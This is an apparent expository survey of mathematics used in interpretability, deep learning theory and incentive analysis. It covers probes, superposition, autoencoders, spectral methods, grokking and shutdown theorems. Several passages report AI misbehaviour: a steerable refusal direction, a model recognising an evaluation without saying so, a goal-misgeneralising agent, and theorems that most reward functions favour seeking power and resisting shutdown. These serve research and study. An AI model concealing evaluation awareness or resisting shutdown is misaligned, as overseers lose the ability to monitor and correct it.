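The probe for a concept can differ from the concept's direction. Suppose "cat" has direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Using $(1, 0)$ as the probe for "cat" would give 0.8 on a happy text with no cats in it. The probe $(1, -4/3)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", because it is perpendicular to the happy direction. But it would be a bad vector for steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the network's behaviour), because it would add 2.8 units of "cat" and remove 2.2 units of "happy".

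Levine describes how Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product that converts probes into steering vectors and makes independent concepts perpendicular. The ordinary inner product has no special status, since a network could stretch its activations in one layer and undo the stretch in the next, which would change the angles between activation vectors but not the function the network computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

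A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers replace the activations' component along the probe's direction with its value from another input and see whether the behaviour changes. In a well-known example from several chat models, one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

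### Why a layer has room for so many

Only 4,096 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than this, as nearly perpendicular directions. To see how many fit, choose each coordinate of a vector by a coin flip, as $+1/64$ or $-1/64$. The vector has length 1, since $4096 \times (1/64)^2 = 1$. The inner product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is a sum of 4,096 random terms that mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of about $1/64$, or 0.016. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a much larger value in $d$ dimensions:

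$$P(|\cos\theta| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With $d = 4096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is $-20.48$ and the probability is at most 2.6 in a billion.

Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. The union bound says that the chance of at least one bad pair is no more than the sum of the chances for each pair, which is below

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\cdot 2e^{-20.48} = N^2 e^{-20.48}.$$

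This is less than 1 when $N$ is at most $e^{10.24}$, or about 28,000. A random choice of 28,000 vectors therefore has some chance of containing no bad pair, so such a set must exist. With 2,800 vectors, a random choice works at least 99% of the time. Doubling the dimension squares the 28,000, giving about 784 million.

### Reading the features back

Superposition causes interference between features. A small network that compresses five features into two dimensions can learn to arrange them as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting their sum onto either direction gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. The network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

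Suppose the 28,000 directions have cosines below 0.1 and at most five features are present, each at strength 1. The readout is then below 0.5 for an absent feature and above 0.6 for a present one, so a threshold separates them. To guarantee the same with 50 features present, the cosines must be below 0.01, which by the formula requires 100 times as many dimensions. In general, the number of dimensions this construction needs grows like $k^2\log m$ for $m$ features with at most $k$ present.

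Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and linear probes does much better. Their proof starts from the table of inner products between probes and feature directions, whose entries must be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most $d$. Noga Alon proved that a table of such low rank has a large entry off the diagonal, and the same holds for every large sub-table. Garg and colleagues then use Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, to count the interfering pairs and show that some probe has enough of them for the errors to add up. Adding a constant and a simple nonlinear function to each probe barely helps.

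These are worst-case results. If 50 features are present and their interference has random signs, the typical error in 4,096 dimensions is only about $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 0.11.

Compressed sensing recovers sparse vectors from far fewer dimensions by allowing the readout to be nonlinear. For example, if three features have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the activation $(0.6,0.8)$ could come from the third feature at strength 1, or from the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.8 together. Compressed sensing selects the combination with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, which here is the third feature alone, with a sum of 1 rather than 1.4.

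A theorem of Emmanuel Candès gives a condition under which this is guaranteed to work. Put the directions in the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, so that $y = \Phi x$. If $\Phi$ changes the squared length of every vector with at most $2s$ nonzero entries by a proportion of at most $\delta$, for some $\delta < 1/\sqrt2$, then the method exactly recovers every $x$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. The condition uses $2s$ because the difference of two such $x$ can have $2s$ nonzero entries. If both gave the same activation, $\Phi$ would send their difference to zero, which the condition rules out. A random matrix usually meets the condition once the dimension exceeds a constant multiple of $s\log(m/s)$, which grows roughly in proportion to $s$ instead of $s^2$. But a network's next layer reads its input mainly through inner products, so the $s^2$ bound for linear readout may better describe what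 the network itself can use.

### Sparse autoencoders and their failures

Compressed sensing assumes that someone already knows the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn both the directions and the strengths from recorded activations. In its basic form it computes $x = \max(0, Ey + c)$, where training adjusts the matrix $E$, the vector $c$ and the dictionary $\Phi$ to minimise the average of

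$$\|y - \Phi x\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i |x_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises using many features, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of $\Phi$ must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could reduce the second term by shrinking every $x_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The second term also pushes training to merge separate features that always appear together. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and always appear together at strength 1. Representing them separately adds $2\alpha$ to the loss. One merged direction, $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$, reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41 and adds only $1.41\alpha$.

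The same arithmetic explains absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Let $v_1$ mean "starts with S" and $v_2$ mean "snake". Because "snake" always starts with S, the autoencoder reduces the penalty by adding $v_1$ to its "snake" direction. Its "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "snake", so anyone relying on that feature to find words that start with S would miss this one. In a related problem called splitting, a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends on the size the researcher chose.

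The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting point, and only 30% of the features matched. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across 113 datasets, probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Autoencoders also reconstructed activations poorly, at least in early versions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

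Classical theorems guarantee that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its columns, if the strengths are exactly sparse and the features appear in sufficiently varied combinations. Real features often occur together, which breaks the second condition. Levine's problem MAIS-03 is to determine how much features can co-occur before the autoencoder's objective leads it to merge them. This is a more precise version of a question in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

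### Computing takes more room than storing

A network must also compute with its features. A simple example is to permute them, so that each feature $i$ in the input produces an assigned feature $j$ in the output. There are $m!$ ways to assign $m$ features, so specifying one takes $\log_2 m!$ bits, or roughly $m\log_2 m$. If the input and output directions are fixed, the weights must contain all this information. A $4096 \times 4096$ matrix with 8 bits per weight holds about 134 million bits, enough for an arbitrary permutation of at most 6.3 million features. Doubling the width quadruples the number of bits, whereas it squares the number of features that the earlier guarantee says can be stored.

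Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved bounds of this kind in 2024 for permutations and for logical operations on pairs of features. Computing $m$ outputs requires at least about $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons, and they constructed networks that come close to this bound. Superposition therefore helps with computation, since $\sqrt{m\log m}$ is much smaller than $m$, but without the exponential savings it gives for storage.

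### Circles and triangles

Some features need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can separate the days well. For example, if Monday is at $(1,0)$ and the other days follow at equal steps around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. With two coordinates, "two days later" is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. When the researchers intervened on the circle, the models' answers to questions about days changed accordingly. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work suggesting that refusal and truthfulness are also multi-dimensional.

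For belief states, theory predicts the whole shape in advance. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols that depend on them. An observer of the symbols can track a probability for each state, as an agent does in a partially observable MDP. These probabilities add up to 1, so with three states each belief is a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. For some processes, the set of reachable points is a fractal.

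Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of such a process. They then fitted a linear map from its activations to the triangle, and the predicted fractal appeared. In a second process, some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network's activations also distinguished these beliefs, with the information spread over several layers. The researchers knew the hidden states of these toy processes, but no one can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text. The result also shows a limit of sparse autoencoders. Beliefs are linearly readable but not sparse, and an autoencoder would tend to split the continuous triangle into many separate features.

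### Questions from algebra

The rotations that add days of the week are an example of a representation. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the six ways of reordering three objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all of its matrices into smaller blocks. For a finite group, the squares of the sizes of the irreducible representations add up to the number of operations. For the six reorderings, $1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 = 6$. The first representation sends every reordering to 1, the second sends each to $+1$ if it takes an even number of swaps and $-1$ if odd, and the third consists of the symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

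Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on a group's multiplication table compute products using some of the group's irreducible representations. Marchetti and colleagues proved that some networks must use such representations. If a network's output stays the same when the group shifts the input, and the function it computes determines its weights up to a change of coordinates at each neuron, then each neuron's weights must form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map.

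Neither result predicts which representations a network will learn, and these vary between training runs. Levine's MAIS-05 is the problem of finding the probability that a network learns each possible set of representations, given its width and how strongly training penalises large weights.

### Is a complete explanation still the goal?

Superposition is possible, but that does not prove that networks rely on it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. After ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in its last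 layer are easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the two ends of each neuron's range separately and found that about 90% of these ends had one main function.

Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata describes his own percentages as rough and dependent on the choice of thresholds. If Cammarata is right, autoencoders may be unnecessary for individual neurons. The geometry would still matter, because the neurons in a transformer's layers add their outputs to a shared vector that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron were perfectly clean.

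For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

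Some newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. But training rewards only the reconstruction, so, as with sparse autoencoders, a low reconstruction error does not show that the explanation is the right one.

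Other tools are plain linear algebra. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a middle layer using an average of many Jacobians, which are matrices of partial derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a Jacobian to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved lens is still a single matrix for each layer.

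The change of priorities gives people less reason to learn this mathematics in order to recover every feature in a large model. Theory about when a partial reading is reliable becomes more important, since Lindsey says the new monitoring tools are not yet dependable enough to be a main line of defence.

### How much to learn

A second course in linear algebra should cover changes of basis, projections, least squares, rank and the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into rotations and stretches. Together with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this material is enough to fit a probe, distinguish it from a steering vector, and follow Garg and colleagues' construction for storing features. Their lower bound also requires some graph theory. Work on MAIS-03 requires convex optimisation and dictionary learning theory, and work on MAIS-05 requires representations of finite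 groups and analysis of training dynamics.

MAIS-04 has an easier starting point. The problem is to determine how well small networks, like the one that produced the pentagon, can perform if their feature directions must stay nearly perpendicular. As a first case, Levine suggests adding a penalty on the average squared inner product between directions, and proving or refuting that this also reduces the largest overlap. This isn't obvious, because the average can fall while the worst pair gets closer together. Someone with this preparation could train networks with a handful of features to look for a counterexample, then try to prove that the counterexample is valid.

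## What do random matrices, kernel limits and statistical mechanics add to deep learning theory?

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, recall an experiment in which leading neural networks reached zero training error even on random labels. A class of models that can fit any labels on its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the classical generalisation guarantees no longer apply. Yet the same networks usually do well on new data when trained on real labels.

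It is also puzzling that a language model's average loss falls smoothly during training while some of its abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if a hazardous ability can appear after a little more training, tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

Singular learning theory approaches both puzzles through a Bayesian learner's free energy. The tools in this section come from probability and physics, and they assume a network or dataset so large that random details average out. Many of them describe gradient descent directly.

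### What pure noise looks like

Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 features on each of 2,000 samples, and every measurement is independent noise with variance 1. A covariance matrix records how each pair of features varies together. The true one has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The matrix estimated from the samples has an error of only about 0.02 in each off-diagonal entry, but there are about half a million pairs, and together these errors spread the eigenvalues widely. For $p$ features and $n$ samples, with $\gamma = p/n$, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues of a large noise matrix fill the interval from

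$$(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad (1+\sqrt\gamma)^2.$$

Here $\gamma = 1/2$, and the interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.91. A direction with almost three times the expected variance may therefore be pure noise.

Now suppose one direction has a larger true variance than the others. It produces an eigenvalue outside the interval only if that variance exceeds $1+\sqrt\gamma$, or about 1.71. For example, a true variance of 3 gives an eigenvalue near 3.75, clearly outside the interval, while a true variance of 1.5 gives no outlier. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this threshold, called the BBP transition, to look for structure in activations.

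A similar test works on weights, if trained weights are roughly a learned signal added to random noise. It uses singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed every singular value above the noise edge from the attention matrices of the language model Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In LLaMA-1-7B, removing many values below the edge lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

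This comparison makes the split look cleaner than it is. The outliers are by definition the largest values, so removing them changes a matrix far more than removing smaller ones. Some values below the edge also carry information. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing about 7,000 of them from one type of attention matrix lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The noise edge is a reasonable first guess at where the structure is, but it does not show which parts of a network are safe to ignore.

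### Why more parameters can help

The same eigenvalues explain double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Hastie and colleagues derived it exactly for linear regression. Let the target be a weighted sum of $p$ independent features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true weights. For large $n$ and $p$, the expected squared error, beyond the noise in the new observation itself, is

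$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1,\\[2mm] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1. \end{cases}$$

With $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Features per sample, $\gamma$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error $R$ | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Fitting the weights requires dividing by the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which magnifies the noise wherever an eigenvalue is small. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.003, and at $\gamma = 1$ the noise interval reaches zero and the error grows without limit. Beyond $\gamma = 1$, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. With more features, it can spread the fit over more, smaller weights, which reduces the effect of the noise.

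In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as it is at $\gamma = 0.5$, and a well-chosen penalty on large weights gives a lower error at every $\gamma$. Larger models have the lowest error in another case that Hastie and colleagues solved, where the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden causes. Each new feature adds information about those causes, so the error can keep falling as the model grows, which looks more like what happens in neural networks.

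### When a network barely moves

Regression is linear in its weights and a neural network is not, but a very wide network can behave as if it were. Take a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i \max(0, a_i x),$$

whose weights start at random values of size about 1.

1. The slope of the output in each weight has size about $1/\sqrt m$.
2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so by about $1/\sqrt m$. Each move changes the output by about $1/m$. There are about $m$ of them, all pushing the same way, so the output changes by about 1.
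3. The error from treating the slopes as constant comes from products of two small moves. Each product is about $1/m$. Adding $m$ of them and multiplying by the $1/\sqrt m$ in front gives at most about $1/\sqrt m$.

With 10,000 hidden units, the output changes substantially while each weight moves by only about 0.01. In the limit the network equals its linear approximation,

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0),$$

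where $w_0$ is the starting point and $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes. The approximation is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in $x$.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such lists, $K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0)$. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. With squared error and small steps, each example $x_j$ with label $y_j$ pushes the weights along $\nabla f(x_j)$ in proportion to its remaining error. Taking the inner product with $\nabla f(x)$ gives

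$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K(x, x_j)\,\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

The error along each eigenvector of $K$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue 10 is therefore learned ten times as fast as one with eigenvalue 1.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the network learns no new features. Hidden unit $i$ computes $\max(0, a_i x)$, and $a_i$ hardly changes during training, so the network only reweights the random features it started with. Researchers call this lazy training. If we replace $1/\sqrt m$ with $1/m$, each slope is about $1/m$, so the weights have to move by about 1 to change the output by about 1, which requires a larger learning rate. The hidden units then adapt to the data. This is called the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

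*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that lazy networks often need much more data than real ones. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is nearly lazy, so the kernel may still be useful there.

### A model of sudden learning

Physicists describe a magnet by its overall magnetisation instead of tracking every atom, and they call such a summary an order parameter. Suppose a learner and a teacher each classify inputs by the sign of an inner product with their own weights. The only order parameter needed is the angle between their weight vectors. On inputs pointing in random directions, they disagree with probability equal to this angle divided by 180°, so at 30° they disagree on one input in six, whether there are ten weights or a million.

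The other main step is to average over random datasets, which lets statistical mechanics compute the typical case rather than bound the worst case, as learning theory usually does. In a large system, almost every dataset gives nearly the same answer, as in the double descent formula. A phase transition occurs when an order parameter changes abruptly as a setting, such as the amount of data, passes a critical value.

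Deep linear networks show how learning can come in steps. Levine presents the solution found by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by two weights, $u$ and $v$, and should learn the product $s$. With loss $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$, gradient descent gives $du/dt = v(s-uv)$ and $dv/dt = u(s-uv)$. If the weights start equal, their product $a = uv$ obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

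where $a_0$ is its starting value. While $a$ is small it grows in proportion to itself, so almost nothing seems to happen for a long time. A larger network with suitably aligned starting weights splits into independent copies of this equation, one for each singular value of the matrix relating inputs to outputs. With two patterns of strengths 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001:

| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Loss |
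|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes visible progress on the weak one. Smaller starting values lengthen the waits between these stages of progress and make the loss curve look more like a staircase.

These steps are smooth, but adding a third layer and a penalty on large weights creates a barrier. With three equal weights $w$ and a target of 1, let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-w^3)^2 + 0.45w^2$. The loss is 0.50 at $w = 0$, where the network has learned nothing, and 0.40 at the best solution, near $w = 0.87$. On any path between them, the loss rises to about 0.51. Plain gradient descent that starts near zero therefore stays there. Random variation between batches of training data can eventually push the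 weights over the barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so at a fixed learning rate, each equal increase in batch size multiplies the wait by the same factor.

### Grokking, and what causes the delay

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. A small network learning to add modulo $p$ gets its training examples right early, and much later it quite suddenly gets unseen ones right too. This differs from the staircase, where the training loss itself falls late.

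One explanation of grokking is that the network first fits the training examples using its random starting features (lazy training), then slowly learns better ones (rich training). Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that this requires a starting kernel poorly suited to the task and a dataset large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that it generalises immediately. They found supporting evidence in handwritten-digit recognition and one-layer transformers.

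Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel instead model grokking as a phase transition between a memorising state and a generalising one. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reports that others compare it to the slow settling of glass. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could enter the rich, feature-learning regime by crossing a barrier. A true phase transition should get sharper in larger systems, which researchers can test.

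Predictions of the grokking delay have had mixed success. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step, which suggests a delay inversely proportional to both the decay strength and the learning rate. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested this theory on small transformers and found the predicted exponential decay, but at 0.24 times the rate the theory gives for plain gradient descent. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicted the time remaining from how evenly a spectrum is spread, and explained only about half of the variation.

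### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Some apparent jumps in performance come from the way researchers score a test. If a model gets each of ten digits right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.9 per digit, this rises to about 35%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that such scoring accounts for part of what people call emergence.

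Other jumps reflect changes inside the network, and researchers can sometimes forecast them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They depend on a simpler head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The simpler head appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy repeated text, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs learned to copy. A rule based on the training loss predicted that order equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on two new setups, where it was right in 19 of 20 runs.

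The rule failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, raising a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time, but the alarm still came at a roughly constant point, about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance.

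This is the most practical result here for safety, but it covers small models and an ability with a precursor that researchers already knew about. It doesn't help predict an ability nobody has thought to look for. The forecast also relied on knowledge of the circuit, and no solved model yet explains the 84%.

### Are the solvable models too simple?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of one part of training can be useful without explaining the whole model. This is their reply to the common objection that a deep linear network has too little in common with a large language model. Their best example is the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which extends the feature-learning scaling to every layer. Under µP, the best learning rate should stay nearly constant as a network gets wider. In tests on transformers it did, whereas under the usual scaling the best rate fell with width. Developers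 can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one.

A quadratic model of the loss also predicts when gradient descent becomes unstable. On the loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so the steps grow once the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In image classifiers trained with the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. The quadratic model correctly predicts this threshold, but it wrongly predicts that training should then diverge. Explaining why it doesn't requires the cubic term in the expansion of the loss.

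These successes concern broad quantities such as learning rates, curvature and average error. Safety often depends on which of several equally good solutions a network finds. Levine's example is an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the coin was placed elsewhere. His problem MAIS-08 reduces this to one dimension and concerns the probability that a two-layer network learns "move right". For linear policies, the input encoding provably determines the outcome, whatever the random initialization. Under suitable conditions, the infinite-width limits give the same result. The problem is open for networks of finite width, even with two hidden units. The objection is therefore stronger for safety than for engineering.

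### Ways in from physics and probability

Simon and colleagues list undergraduate mathematics, familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn as the only definite prerequisites. They advise newcomers to run simple experiments often.

Someone with a physics degree already knows eigenvalues, differential equations and order parameters, so they mainly need to learn regression, generalisation and how to train a network. They could begin by reproducing the staircase above. A good next step is Levine's MAIS-07, on whether complexity, in the sense of singular learning theory, rises as the loss falls down the staircase. The first check is to run the local learning coefficient estimator along a simulated staircase. The problem includes defining the right quantity, because the usual definition fails on the plateaus.

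Several programmes recruit physicists. Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon for them in July 2025 with the research organisations PIBBSS and Timaeus. The organisers warned that terms such as "universality" may not carry over cleanly from physics. Levine also recommends the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

Someone trained in probability can start with Hastie and colleagues' theorem for independent features, which follows from standard random matrix theory. Correlated features and random nonlinear networks require more advanced tools, especially resolvents, which encode all of a matrix's eigenvalues in one function. MAIS-08 suits this background because even its smallest open case is a calculation about random starting weights and gradient descent.

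## What mathematics supports results on power-seeking, corrigibility and incentives?

The agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin had a goal its developers never intended. Theories of training are meant to predict which goal an agent learns, while incentive analysis starts from a goal or a range of possible goals. The main worry is that agents with very different goals might all have a reason to gain power and resist shutdown.

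### The Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process, an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected discounted reward from every state. Let $V^*(s)$ be this highest value from state $s$. Let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the earlier example of a machine that runs slow or fast. The Bellman equation is

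$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

A policy is optimal exactly when it chooses a maximising action in every state.

This gives a quick way to check a policy. For the machine, "fast when cool, slow when hot" is worth 15.26 from the cool state and 14.74 from the hot one. Running slow once when cool, then returning to the policy, is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 15.26 = 14.74$, which is less than 15.26. Running fast once when hot is worth 8.63, which is less than 14.74. Since no single change helps, no combination of changes does either. A program can find the values by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

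### Why most rewards favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal policies have in common across reward functions. In a simple case, one action shuts the agent down permanently, and another leads to a state from which it can reach any of $n$ lasting outcomes. The agent weights future reward so heavily that only the final outcome matters.

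Suppose shutdown has the highest reward. Swapping its reward with that of the first outcome makes that outcome the best, so the agent stays on. The same works for each of the other outcomes. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore yields $n$ that favour staying on, and none of these comes from two different starting points, because undoing the swap recovers the original. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and staying on is optimal with probability

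$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 80% for four outcomes and 99% for 99.

The general theorem starts from any reward function and counts the ways of reassigning its rewards to states, so it doesn't need a probability distribution over rewards. The proof writes the value of a policy as an inner product $f \cdot r$, where $f$ lists the discounted number of visits to each state and $r$ lists the rewards. One action gives at least as many options as another if its possible visit lists include a copy of the other's with the states relabelled. Under further conditions on which states each action can reach, at least as many reassignments then favour the first action as favour the second.

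Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Subtracting it excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can choose among three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4.

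An action that gives an agent more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner's online explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes a small environment where giving up all further choice is optimal for about 91% of reward functions drawn from a particular distribution.

### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

The shutdown result assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a policy that is optimal when future rewards count heavily. It also counts every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers choose rewards deliberately.

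The choice of states matters too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. With four outcomes outside, the chance that staying out is optimal falls from 80% with a single off state to 40% with six outcomes inside Dreamland. If we accept this conclusion, developers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, but then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either, unless we have a separate reason to think that trained agents' goals treat states evenly.

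Turner also has doubts, because reward during training adjusts a network's weights, and the trained network need not try to obtain reward. In May 2023 he added a note to his explainer calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

By then, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had extended the theory beyond optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers any decision procedure with adjustable settings. Suppose that whenever the procedure chooses shutdown, $n$ different rearrangements of its settings would make it stay on, and that no two of these changes lead to the same settings. Then at least $n$ times as many settings make it stay on as make it shut down. The procedure need not be intelligent. For example, a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only on a 1 meets the condition with $n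 = 5$, though a program that always shuts down does not meet it. The result still counts all settings equally, however.

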